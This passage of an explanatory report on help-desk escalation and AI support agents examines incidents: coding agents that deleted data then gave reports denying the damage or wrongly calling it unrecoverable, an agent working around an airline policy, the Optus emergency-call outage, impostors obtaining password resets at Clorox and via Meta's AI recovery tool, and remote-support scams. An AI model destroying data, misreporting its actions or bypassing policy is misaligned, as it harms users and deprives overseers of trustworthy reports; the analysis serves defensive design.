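Developers may be able to make such accounts more reliable. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* quotes a December 2025 article about a method that rewards a model's confessions only for honesty and does not penalise the bad behaviour they reveal. Other researchers questioned how far to trust even a model trained this way. Crane had only asked a programming agent why it had deleted his data. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, found that some agents' reports missed or denied the damage.

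Logs are much better evidence of what happened. The software around an agent can record each command, its time, the credential used and the reply. The request that Crane published shows exactly which action the agent called and on which volume. A log can't show why the agent acted, though, and borrowed credentials make it harder to tell who made a request. Railway's servers would have received a valid request with Crane's token, so an investigator would also need Cursor's record of the agent's commands, kept somewhere the agent could not edit.

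Anthropic's automatic approval system applies a similar principle before an action takes place. A second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve something dangerous. Investigators could likewise establish what happened from the commands before reading the agent's account.

A person's account in a postmortem has some of the same weaknesses. People misremember, protect themselves, and may give in to an accuser. Blameless postmortems give them less reason to distort their accounts, and colleagues can check what they say against the logs. But a person can also remember what they believed at the time, which the logs don't record. GitLab's engineer could explain that he thought he was working on the secondary server, which made sense of a command that otherwise looked absurd.

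It is unclear whether an agent's later explanation draws on anything comparable. The nearest equivalent is the reasoning it wrote before running the command, when the result was not yet available and nobody had accused it of anything. That reasoning is worth saving, although even it may not reflect what led to the command.

After an error, an agent could still help by listing the commands it ran, the credentials it used, and what it has not checked. It should not declare data unrecoverable without consulting the documentation, and even then someone should try the restore or ask the provider. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knows, he would have challenged the agent's claim and found it was wrong.

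## Optus, 2025: support calls that were not passed on

The agents at Replit and PocketOS kept working on problems they should have handed to a person, and human support staff make the same mistake. On 18 September 2025, a change to network equipment at the Australian telecoms company Optus stopped many customers from reaching Triple Zero (000), the national emergency number. Five of them reported the problem to Optus's contact centre, but nobody there told the engineers.

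### How the emergency calls failed

Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades went well, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), but problems began with the sixteenth, at an exchange in South Australia. Optus's board later commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company. She found that the two companies had made at least ten mistakes.

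The trade newsletter CommsDay summarised her findings in articles that the telecoms association TelSoc republished. An Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution", although none of the six earlier upgrades of this type of firewall had involved doing so. Isolating it meant locking a gateway that carried calls. Optus said in a submission to parliament, quoted in iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, that staff are supposed to redirect traffic before they lock a gateway. Nokia had picked a written procedure from 2022 that lacked this step, and three Nokia reviewers did not notice. Nokia also rated the change "no impact", so the change skipped a deeper review, much as Rogers' change had. Nokia told Optus that the work would take place that night and went ahead without receiving a reply.

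Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight. Ordinary calls soon moved to other gateways, but most emergency calls did not. An alarm went off within minutes, and Nokia's engineers attributed it to the planned work. After a second alarm about half an hour later, Optus opened an incident and asked whether the firewall work explained it, but nobody investigated. Checks after the change showed call failures rising, but the engineers missed this.

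Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in a few regions. The blocked calls never reached Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, so it did not notice the failure either, as iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports.

The official figures differ. James Chisholm, a deputy secretary in the communications department, told the Senate that the outage had kept over 600 calls from connecting and was linked to three deaths (Chisholm, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). Schott's later review counted 605 attempted calls, of which 150 eventually connected and 455 never did, and linked two deaths to the outage. Newell, in *Optus triple-0 failure*, gives 105 connected calls instead of 150, probably by mistake, because CommsDay's breakdown (66 through other networks and 84 through other parts of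 Optus's) adds up to 150. The telecoms regulator, ACMA (2026), has since taken Optus to court, alleging that it breached two legal duties on 1,005 occasions. This figure counts alleged breaches, so it can't be compared directly with the number of callers.

### Five customers and a script

The five customers contacted Optus between 10:13 am and 2:11 pm, and each described the problem correctly. The operators followed a script to check whether the caller was in immediate danger. If not, they looked for a fault in the caller's phone or the nearby network. One caller eventually asked for advice on buying a new phone.

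OverSixty reports that the chief executive, Stephen Rue, said the contact centre had "no red flags" because Optus had not yet detected the failure. But the calls were warning signs. The contact centre assumed there was no outage because the engineers had not announced one, which was partly because the contact centre had not passed on the calls.

Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm. It declared a major incident at 1:51 and told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20, 49 minutes after the ambulance service's report. Service returned within minutes. If Optus had responded the same way to the first customer's report, emergency calls would have been working again soon after 11 am, more than three hours earlier. The last customer called 20 minutes after Optus declared the major incident, and the contact centre did not escalate that call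 either.

Schott blamed "a lack of care" and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who locked the gateway followed the chosen, peer-reviewed procedure exactly, and that the review barely explores why people made the choices they did. The contact centre supports this objection, because its operators seem to have followed their script, and more discipline would only have made them follow it more closely. The script needed an instruction for a customer who was safe but could not reach Triple Zero.

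### Escalation to skill and to authority

A technician can escalate to someone with more skill, such as a network engineer, which ITIL calls functional escalation. A technician can also escalate to someone with more authority, such as the manager who can declare an emergency, which ITIL calls hierarchical escalation. Optus was slow at both. The contact centre did not escalate the calls to the engineers, and the engineers kept control of the incident when they should have passed it to the company's central crisis team. That team took over only the next morning, once Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, knew how many calls had failed and that people had died.

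Most help desks use some version of these triggers:

| Trigger | Example | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A fault stops a whole office from working | A specialist, and the manager on duty |
| Elapsed time | A ticket has gone four hours without a diagnosis | A specialist |
| Repeated failed fixes | The second repair of a shared drive has failed | A specialist |
| Security or safety | A user reports a stolen laptop, or cannot call an ambulance | The team on call, at once |
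| Lack of authorisation | A user wants access to the payroll folder | The owner of the folder |

Choosing the wrong kind of escalation can do harm. If a technician sends the payroll request to a more skilled colleague, the colleague may well find a way to grant the access, even though neither of them is authorized to approve it.

### What a good handover contains

A good handover should let the next person continue without starting again. Besides the tests, results and logs, it includes the user's complaint in the user's own words, the current state of the system, any changes already made, and a specific request with a deadline. It also separates what the sender saw from what the sender thinks it means. An operator at Optus might have written: "Customer's calls to Triple Zero fail. Her other calls work. She has restarted the phone. I don't know whether others are affected. Please make a test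 call from her area now." An engineer could act on that message even if the operator suspected that the phone was at fault.

Optus's messages to the government that afternoon show why the line about what the sender doesn't know matters. At 2:45 pm, the company told the department about a problem with Triple Zero. Seven minutes later, it added that the problem was over and that up to 10 calls might have been affected. It had not yet extracted the records of failed calls, so saying that it did not yet know how many there were would have been more accurate and more alarming. By midnight it knew of more than 600, but the department did not learn the full extent until about 3:30 the next afternoon.

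The sender also remains responsible until somebody accepts the handover. SBS News' *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says* describes one way a message can go missing. Nokia sent a message about the planned work, got no answer, and treated the silence as permission. An agent can easily make both mistakes, because the software may report "message sent" whether or not anyone has read it.

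### When to act alone

If handing over cost nothing, an agent could do it every time. A simple rule weighs the cost against the risk. The agent should act alone only if

p × L < C

where p is the chance that it is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and C is the cost of handing over, including the other person's time and the user's wait. The left side is the average loss from acting alone. The rule assumes that the person who takes over gets it right, so it slightly favours handing over.

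Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of being wrong and a handover costs $30. If it is about to restart a stuck print service, a mistake would cost $50 in lost printing time. The average loss is 0.02 × $50 = $1, well below $30, so it should restart the service. Now suppose it is about to delete a user profile, the folder that holds an employee's files and settings, because it has concluded that the employee has left the company. If that is wrong, the loss is $5,000. The average loss is 0.02 × $5,000 = $100, so it should hand over, even though it is 98% likely to be right.

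The estimate of p also matters more for deleting the profile than for restarting the print service. The agent could restart the service even if it were wrong more than half the time, since the break-even point is 60%. The break-even point for deleting the profile is 0.6%, so an agent that put its chance of error at 0.5% would delete it, and one that put it at 2% would not.

The same calculation makes Optus's contact centre look worse. An operator who blamed the phone was probably right about most such calls. But if even one report in a hundred meant that a whole region could not call an ambulance, the average harm from not passing a report on was far greater than the effort of sending an engineer one message.

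### Why an agent can get the sum wrong

An agent rarely has good evidence for p. An agent with a 2% error rate would still get through 100 profile deletions without a mistake about 13% of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence. Errors also come in groups. If the staff directory wrongly lists a department as closed, the agent will be wrong about every profile in it, and possibly just as confident each time.

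The agent may know even less about L. The profile might hold only a desktop picture, or it might hold the only copy of three years of research, and the agent can't tell which from the folder's size. Much of the loss falls on people who aren't involved in the ticket, such as the customers waiting for their rental cars on the Saturday after PocketOS lost its database.

Targets can distort this comparison even when the agent has both numbers right. Companies often measure a support agent by the share of tickets it closes without human help. Suppose that target makes each unassisted closure worth $100 to whoever tunes the agent. Handing the ticket to a human then appears to cost $130 instead of $30, so deleting the profile, with its average loss of $100, looks better. The employee who lost her files will probably open a second ticket, but the first will still count as a success. In the extreme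 case, a company removes the handover altogether, as some Instagram users discovered when they could not reach a human.

### Fixed triggers by type of action

It is safer for people to make this calculation in advance, once for each type of action, and have software enforce the result. The agent may restart a print service, but it must hand over to a person before it permanently deletes a profile, grants access, or changes a security setting, however sure it is. It must also hand over after two failed repairs, and whenever a user reports a danger to someone's safety.

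Australian telecoms companies already work under a rule like this. After a major outage, they have to contact people whose emergency calls failed. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026), if a company can't reach a caller or confirm that the caller is safe, it must pass the case to the emergency services. Staff therefore don't have to estimate how likely it is that the caller is safe.

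Optus has adopted a fixed trigger of its own. Three days after the outage, Rue announced that the contact centre would have to escalate every customer report of a Triple Zero failure. Optus (2026) says customer service staff can now escalate directly to a team that monitors Triple Zero around the clock. The company also makes about 2,000 test calls a day across small regions (TelSoc, 2026), so it depends less on customers to discover faults. These measures don't prevent outages, and another one blocked 46 emergency calls in 2026, although Optus said it responded "immediately" (Information Age, *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*, 2026).

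Fixed triggers can cost more than they save. If the agent handles 200 profile deletions a month, handing them all over costs $6,000. With a 2% error rate, that prevents an average loss of $20,000. But if the true rate is 0.2%, it prevents only $2,000, so the company spends $4,000 a month more than it saves. That may be a fair price while nobody knows the true rate, and the company can relax the trigger once it has checked enough cases.

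Reducing L is often cheaper than handing over. If deleted profiles stay recoverable for 30 days and restoring one costs $100, the average loss falls to $2, so the agent can reasonably delete them itself.

### Do agents hand over when they should?

Some customer-service benchmarks test this by giving the agent a tool that transfers the customer to a person. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had agents work for an invented airline and an invented shop, with a language model playing the customer. The agent had a written policy to transfer customers only when it could not handle their requests. The benchmark then compared the final state of the company's database with the correct one.

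This scoring is a poor measure of handovers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The correct outcome in those tasks was an unchanged database, so an agent that ignored the customer could score as well as one that explained the problem and transferred the call.

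*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company, where the agent has to talk customers through changes on their own phones. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of these tasks, compared with 74% of the shop tasks. In August 2025 OpenAI reported 96.7% on the phone tasks for GPT-5. Models have become much better at finishing support calls, but an overall score doesn't separate transfers made too early from those made too late.

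One failed task is more informative than the totals. A customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow, so the correct response under the benchmark was to refuse. In its November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described how the model upgraded the customer's cabin and then changed the flight, both of which the policy allowed. Anthropic presented this as legitimate problem-solving, and the customer would surely agree, but the airline might have preferred the agent to ask before working around its rule.

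The 2026 studies of clarifying questions are closer to the decision in the formula, though they tested whether agents ask a question, not whether they give up the task. The agents often failed to ask. Those that Ji and colleagues tested asked more questions when requests were ambiguous, so they responded somewhat to p, but they hardly responded to the loss, L. A fixed trigger makes up for this weakness because the people who set it have already taken the loss into account.

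### Agents that escalate everything

An agent that hands over every ticket satisfies every trigger, but it only forwards messages, and at a high cost. At $30 each, 1,000 handovers a week cost $30,000. If each takes a technician ten minutes, they take 167 hours, or about four full-time jobs. Simply telling a model to ask when unsure can push it toward handing over everything, as Li and colleagues found with models that asked about every query.

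The people who receive the tickets also become less careful. If one handover in 200 is serious, a technician who approves all of them without reading is right 99.5% of the time, and will probably feel efficient. Something similar may have happened with the alarms on the night of the outage. Planned work often causes alarms, and Surfing Complexity notes that such signals are often ambiguous. Nokia's engineers correctly attributed the alarm to the planned change, but wrongly concluded from this that it was harmless.

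Triple Zero handles this problem by filtering calls. The Department of Infrastructure reports that first-stage operators answered 11.7 million calls in 2025, passed just over 9 million to the police, fire or ambulance services, and dealt with the other 2.7 million or so themselves. A help desk can do the same by sending an agent's routine handovers to Tier 1 and reserving the direct line to engineers for the few triggers that involve safety, security or a possible outage.

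Each week, a specialist could read 50 tickets that the agent closed alone, looking for ones it should have passed on, and 50 that it passed on, looking for ones it could have handled. If the specialist counted only the second kind of error, the agent would slowly learn to keep tickets it should pass on, as Optus's contact centre did with calls.

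## Clorox, 2023, and Meta, 2026: resetting accounts for impostors

Optus's contact centre failed to act on five true reports, but a help desk can also go wrong by acting on a false one, such as a stranger's claim to be an employee who has lost her password. In August 2023, according to a lawsuit, help desk staff working for the cleaning products company Clorox reset passwords for an impostor, who used them to attack the company's network. In the spring of 2026, an AI-assisted tool at Meta sent password reset links for Instagram accounts to people who did not own them.

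### The procedure at Clorox

The IT services company Cognizant had run Clorox's help desk for over a decade. Employees called it when they needed a new password. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) sets out the procedure that Clorox says it gave the desk:

1. Send the employee to MyID, Clorox's tool for verifying employees and letting them reset their own passwords.
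2. If MyID is not available, ask for the manager's name and the employee's MyID user name before resetting anything.
3. Afterwards, email both the employee and the manager about the reset.

Clorox introduced this version in January 2023, according to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, and its service desk manager met Cognizant's managers every week. The complaint, as CISO2CISO quotes it, alleges that Cognizant's desk lead confirmed that the team had been trained on these steps, commenting "Educated the team".

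The second step was weak even as written, because a stranger can often find a manager's name online and companies rarely treat user names as secret. The third step also has a gap. An impostor who has just taken over an employee's account may be able to read and delete the email sent to it, so the manager's copy is more useful.

### The calls of 11 August 2023

According to The Record's account of the complaint, the caller posed as an employee and asked for a new password for Okta, a service that controls logins to other work systems. The agent first asked the caller to connect to the company's VPN. Insurance Journal quotes the caller's reply from the complaint: "I don't have a password, so I can't connect." The agent then reset both the VPN and Okta passwords.

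The caller then reported trouble with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. The agent reset that too. In further calls that day, the desk reset it again, reset the Okta login again, and changed the phone number that received the employee's codes. In total, the desk made six changes to one person's access that day. Clorox alleges that nobody verified the caller at any point or sent the required emails.

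The intruder used this access to find a second employee, who worked in IT security, and called the desk to have that person's authentication reset too. The second account had privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but had to take nearly all its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand.

These are one side's allegations, based on recordings that are only partly public. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist quoted by Insurance Journal, said a fair evaluation would need the full transcripts. She added that if the caller really only had to ask, the help desk was negligent.

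### Cognizant's denial and the state of the lawsuit

Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025 for $380 million plus punitive damages. SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack* reports that about $49 million of the $380 million is for repairs and the rest is for lost business. Clorox has received $100 million from insurers.

Cognizant denies responsibility. Its spokesman Jeff DeMarrais, quoted in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, called Clorox's internal cybersecurity system "inept". He said Clorox had hired Cognizant for "a narrow scope of help desk services", not to manage cybersecurity, and that Cognizant had reasonably performed those services.

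The second point is a weak answer to the allegation, because resetting passwords is help desk work even under a narrow contract, and DeMarrais did not address whether the agents had verified the caller. His first point is stronger, because a few phone calls to a help desk should not be enough to bring down a company's network. Rom Carmel, whose company Apono sells tools for limiting access, rejected Cognizant's defence but told Security Boulevard that authentication alone is not enough and that companies should also remove access people don't currently need.

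In March 2026, a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit continue, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The contract's cap on damages did not cover gross negligence, so the court declined to strike out the $380 million claim at this stage, the law firm Hunton explains in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* The ruling did not decide whether Clorox's version of the calls is true.

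Hunton also reports that the court treated password and authentication resets as critical security functions, though Cognizant might have preferred to call them low-level administration. The court seems right, because almost all the risk in a reset lies in who receives it. Resets look like standard changes because they are frequent, quick and well documented, but any advance approval should cover only resets for people whose identity somebody has confirmed.

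### Meta: reset links to unknown addresses

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failure involving High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram.

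A user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address the user gave didn't match the one on the account, but it sent the link to the new address anyway. Whoever received it could choose a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, Instagram's version of the second proof.

The breach began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May, according to the filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). It may have started earlier. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that hackers on Telegram described the flaw as several months old, though they may have been exaggerating.

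Meta's letter doesn't explain how the company found out. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that word of the method spread on Telegram on 31 May, and that intruders posted pro-Iranian images that weekend on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official. The timing suggests that Meta learned of the problem from the publicity rather than its own monitoring.

The Maine filing lists a total of 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Meta calls its state counts an upper bound, because some people who reset a password this way may have been the accounts' real owners. The total is presumably an upper bound too, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (2026) gives it as "at least 20,225".

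### A persuaded chatbot or a missing check

Press reports and researchers mostly described attackers talking a chatbot into handing over accounts. Ian Goldin, a researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff, and as vulnerable to trickery. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought there had hardly been any trickery, and objected mainly that Meta had let a support bot complete the whole recovery process in one go.

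Meta says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". If that is right, the chatbot forwarded a request, as it was supposed to, and the software behind it failed to check the address.

In both versions of the event, a stranger asked for a reset and got one, but they differ on which part of the system should have blocked it. The hackers' videos can't settle this because they show the conversation and not the code. Meta can see the code, but it is promoting AI support across its products, so it has an interest in calling the failure an ordinary bug. "Functioned as intended" is also too favorable a description of a recovery tool that gave accounts to strangers.

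### Why the check belongs in the reset system

If impostors persuaded the chatbot, Meta could train it to refuse more of them, but that would only make attacks succeed less often. If a chatbot refuses 999 out of 1,000 impostors, an impostor who opens 1,000 separate chats still has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. If Meta's account is correct, such training might have made no difference, because the tool relied on other software to do the checking.

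The software that performs the reset should check the request, no matter who sends it or how convincing the conversation was, so that a mistake by the chatbot doesn't give an account to an impostor.

The simplest way to do this is to let the chatbot pass on only the name of the account. The reset system looks up the address on file and sends the link there. Even if an impostor persuades the chatbot, the chatbot cannot enter a different address, so the worst it can do is send the real owner an email she did not ask for. Changing the address on file is a separate request with a stricter check.

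The same design would help a human help desk. At Clorox, the procedure seems to have depended on each agent remembering to follow it. If the reset screen had stayed locked until MyID or the employee's manager confirmed the request, a hurried agent could not have skipped verification. Clorox would presumably have had to provide that screen, so Cognizant's complaint about Clorox's systems has some merit.

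Meta has promised to fix the check at the "recovery entry point" before it relaunches the tool, and to review similar processes on its other platforms. Checking at the point where the system sends the link would be safer, because a check at one entry point does not protect the others, as PocketOS found with Railway's API.

### A skipped step and a missing step

In the Clorox case, if the complaint is accurate, people skipped a step in their instructions, while Meta's software did not perform the step properly for anyone.

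| | Clorox, as alleged | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts affected | Two employees' | Up to 20,225 people's |
| Time until the company noticed | Three hours | 44 days |
| What a fix has to reach | Every agent on the desk | One piece of software |

A careless human agent affects only the calls they answer, and the next agent might ask the right question. The Instagram fault applied to every request that took the same path, at any hour. Over 44 days, 20,225 accounts averages about 460 a day, though more of the takeovers may have happened near the end, when more people knew the method.

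However, software is easier to correct than a human help desk. Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it discovered the problem. Clorox had tried to correct its help desk seven months before the attack, with new instructions and weekly meetings, but it had only Cognizant's assurance that the agents were following the instructions. A few test calls from someone pretending to be an employee would have been much better evidence.

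Clorox probably noticed sooner because one intruder was moving through a single network that its staff were watching. Meta's victims were thousands of separate people, and each case could have looked like an ordinary login problem. Some victims told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human. As at Optus, individual reports may never have reached anyone who could see the pattern.

Meta could have found the fault without any reports. No reset link should go to an address that isn't on the account, so an alert for such links could have gone off on 17 April.

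The number of accounts and the delay don't indicate how much harm an impostor can do. Two accounts were enough for a $380 million claim because one belonged to someone in IT security.

### How to check a reset

The main safeguard is an out-of-band check, which confirms a request through a different channel from the one it arrived by. If someone phones the help desk for a new password, staff call back on the number in the employee's records or ask the employee's manager to confirm in person. The contact details must come from the organisation's own records, because an impostor will supply a number of their own.

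Those records also have to predate the request. Once the desk had changed the phone number on the Clorox employee's account, a code sent to that number would have gone to the impostor. Changing a phone number or email address therefore needs a stricter check than resetting a password, and the new details should not count as proof of identity for perhaps a week.

A single support conversation should not be enough to reset both a password and two-factor authentication. According to both Meta and the hackers, two-factor authentication protected Instagram accounts even though the recovery tool was faulty. It gave no protection at Clorox because the agents who reset the password also reset the two-factor authentication on request.

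The account holder should get a notice as soon as someone requests a reset, at every address and number already on file, and at work the manager should get one too. Software should send these notices, since Clorox alleges that the support agents never sent theirs. A prompt email to the first employee's manager might have stopped the intruder before the calls about the second employee, but only if the manager had read it in time. Notification can be slow when it starts after the damage, as it was at Meta. The Maine filing says users were notified on 19 June, 19 days after the discovery, though *This Week in Security* reports that Instagram had begun sending some people password reset notifications in early June.

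For high-risk accounts, the reset should be delayed after the notice is sent, so that the owner has time to object. In a company, these include the accounts of administrators and people who can make payments. On Instagram, they include well-known accounts and those with short names, since the hackers claimed that some of the names they took were together worth more than half a million dollars. A 24-hour wait would give most owners a chance to cancel the reset. An administrator who is locked out during an outage can't wait that long, so the company needs a faster route that is at least as strict, such as having two colleagues confirm her identity face to face.

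People whose situation the software can't handle should also be able to reach a human. Clorox's complaint shows that a human is not automatically safer. The person who takes over should be able to consider other evidence, such as an identity document or a video call with a manager, but not to waive the check because the caller sounds upset. A second reset on the same account within a day should go straight to the security team, as one of the fixed escalation triggers.

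A troubleshooting agent can still find out what the user has lost, start the out-of-band check, explain the delay and pass the case to a person. It can read the result of the check, but its account should not have permission to change it.

### People who are really locked out

Every check that stops impostors also stops some owners. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 recovery requests a month, 1% of them from impostors, and its check stops 95% of the impostors but wrongly rejects 3% of the owners. The check prevents 950 takeovers and locks out 2,970 owners, about three for every impostor stopped. If human staff can restore nine in ten of those owners' accounts, 297 people remain locked out, which is much easier to justify. How strict the automatic check can reasonably be therefore depends largely on how many wrongly rejected owners staff can help.

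Meta's tool met a need. Krebs on Security quotes another security site's complaint that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. When Meta switched the tool off, legitimate users who had lost their passwords no longer had a faster way to recover their accounts.

A company can be strict about account resets because it knows its employees. Clorox has about 8,000, and each presumably has a manager and colleagues who would recognise her. If an employee fails the identity check, she may lose a day's work while someone confirms who she is. Instagram usually has only the details a user once typed in. Someone who has lost both her phone and her old email account may be able to offer only details that an impostor could also claim.

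Users can prepare for this by adding a second email address or saving recovery codes, but many will not. For those who don't, a platform could accept a new address after a week's delay if it sends repeated notices to all the old contact details and nobody objects. The real owner gets her account back, though a week is a long time to wait if she runs a shop through it. An impostor would succeed only if the owner missed every notice, which is unlikely for an account in daily use but quite likely if the owner is in hospital or has died.

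## Remote-support scams: how trust in a technician is abused

Clorox alleges in its lawsuit that an attacker deceived the help desk by posing as an employee. In a remote-support scam, the scammer instead poses as a technician, and the user lets him control her computer because she thinks he is repairing it. A real technician or a troubleshooting agent might make many of the same requests.

### From a false warning to a payment

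The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes several ways these scams begin. A pop-up in the name of a well-known company warns of a virus and gives a phone number, or someone calls or texts claiming to be that company's technician. Scammers also buy ads and set up websites to reach people searching for help. A user who calls the number on a pop-up may not think of the person who answers as a stranger who approached her, because she made the call.

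For *Dial One for Scam* (2016), Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis called 60 scammers, pretended to know little about computers, and gave them remote access to disposable virtual machines with no malware on them. The scammers connected through ordinary remote-support programs, including TeamViewer. TeamViewer displayed a prominent warning about strangers, and scammers worked the warning into their pitch to reassure the callers.

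Once connected, the scammers used ordinary Windows tools to claim that the computer was infected. In 67% of the calls they showed a list of Windows services, many of which are normally stopped, and blamed hackers for stopping them. In 52% they opened Event Viewer, a log that routinely contains errors. In 40% they ran a command that only lists files, after which a virus warning appeared on the screen. The researchers thought this was probably one of the most convincing tricks, because the warning seemed to come from the user's own computer.

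The scammers were patient and generally kind. They took an average of 17 minutes to name a price, which averaged $290.90. In the last ten calls, the researchers told the scammers they were not convinced. Six stayed polite, but four became rude, and one of those four set a password on the virtual machine before logging out.

The researchers refused to pay, so their study ends when the scammers name a price. The FTC says scammers often insist on gift cards, bank transfers or cryptocurrency, which are hard to get back. Some claim to discover that the victim's name is linked to a serious crime, then transfer her to a supposed government official, who tells her to "protect" her savings by moving them or by handing over gold or cash. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists about 725 complaints about gold couriers, with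 losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint.

Victims may then hear from a scammer who offers to recover the money. The FBI counted 10,516 complaints about these recovery scams from people who reported cryptocurrency losses. The losses totaled $1.4 billion, but that figure also covers victims of other frauds and may include the money they lost in the original scam.

| Stage | What fools people | The norm of honest support it breaks |
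|---|---|---|
| First contact | A familiar company name, or a number the user dialled herself | The user starts the contact, through a channel she already knew |
| Introduction | A job title, badge number or case number | She can verify who it is without the caller's help |
| Remote access | A well-known program with genuine prompts | She can see what happens in the session and stop it |
| Diagnosis | Real messages from her own computer | The technician explains the fault plainly, in terms she can check |
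| Payment | Fear of losing files or savings | Support staff don't ask for passwords or payment during the session |
| Return visit | A caller who already knows what happened | Access ends with the job |

The norm about payment needs qualifying outside the workplace, because repair shops charge for their work. An honest shop can quote a price before it looks for faults, but only a few of the scammers in the study did so.

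### Complaints and losses by age

The FBI received 47,794 complaints about fake technical and customer support in 2025, with losses of $2.13 billion. Only investment fraud and business email fraud cost more. Complaints rose by a third from 2024. Losses rose by 46% over the same period and have more than doubled since 2023.

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 405 | $2.3 million | $5,700 |
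| 20–29 | 3,045 | $45.7 million | $15,000 |
| 30–39 | 4,864 | $119.3 million | $24,500 |
| 40–49 | 5,182 | $261.3 million | $50,400 |
| 50–59 | 5,512 | $283.5 million | $51,400 |
| 60 and over | 21,333 | $1,040.7 million | $48,800 |

People aged 60 and over filed 45% of the complaints and bore nearly half the losses. Their share of complaints rises to 53% if the roughly 7,450 that gave no age are excluded. Older people lost more in total because many more of them complained, even though their average loss was slightly lower than that of people in their forties and fifties. The figures can't show whether scammers target older people more, whether they deceive them more easily, or whether older people are more likely to report scams. Complainants under 60 lost over $700 million, so warnings aimed only at retired people would miss many victims.

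The average loss across all ages was about $44,700, around 150 times the price that Miramirkhani and colleagues were quoted by phone. The comparison is loose because theirs was an asking price for a false repair, while the newer figure is what people reported losing. Still, the increase is consistent with scammers' change from selling a useless service to emptying accounts. Complaints involving cryptocurrency made up 36% of the 2025 total but 57% of the losses.

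### A false help desk on Quick Assist

Quick Assist is a program that comes with Windows 11 and lets one person view or control another's computer. Microsoft (2024) reports that a criminal group began misusing it in mid-April 2024 to get into companies' computer systems.

In some cases, the criminals first filled an employee's mailbox with messages by signing her up for mailing lists. Then one of them phoned, said he was from IT support, and offered to stop the spam. She had not asked for help, but she did have a spam problem, so the call made sense.

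The caller had the victim open Quick Assist and enter a code he read out. One box asked whether she would share her screen, and another whether she would give him control. Both were genuine and correctly described what she was agreeing to. Some victims then saw a fake spam filter update that asked for their sign-in details. From the end of May, the criminals also contacted people on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling service, from accounts with names such as "Help Desk" and "IT Support". The criminals kept their access after the call ended, and in several cases used it to spread ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

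Microsoft suspended the accounts it identified and began adding warnings to Quick Assist. A year later, Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* (2025) reported that users now have to tick a box acknowledging the risk before they share their screen. SecurityBrief UK quotes the report as calling this pause "security friction". Neowin's *Microsoft shares detailed guidance for AI scams* reports that Microsoft blocks an average of 4,415 suspicious connection attempts a day, about 5.46% of the total. That implies around 81,000 attempts a day worldwide, most of them presumably genuine.

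A tick box gives a distracted person a moment to think, but a caller can talk them through it, as the scammers did with TeamViewer's warning. Microsoft also recommends that organisations replace Quick Assist with Remote Help, a separate product that authenticates help desk connections. That looks like the better protection because the software verifies the helper, so the employee doesn't have to.

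These scams continued in 2026. In April, Microsoft described criminals who posed as help desk staff on Teams. Their targets saw a label marking the contact as external and a screen asking whether to accept or block it, but they accepted it. The step that gave the criminals remote access often took less than a minute. In a later campaign, according to Microsoft (2026), the criminals installed software without opening a window on the victim's screen, and the software restarted whenever the victim signed in. IntelFusions' *Fake IT help desk calls lead to stolen admin certificates* (2026) describes two more intrusions, in which the criminals gained access that a password reset does not remove.

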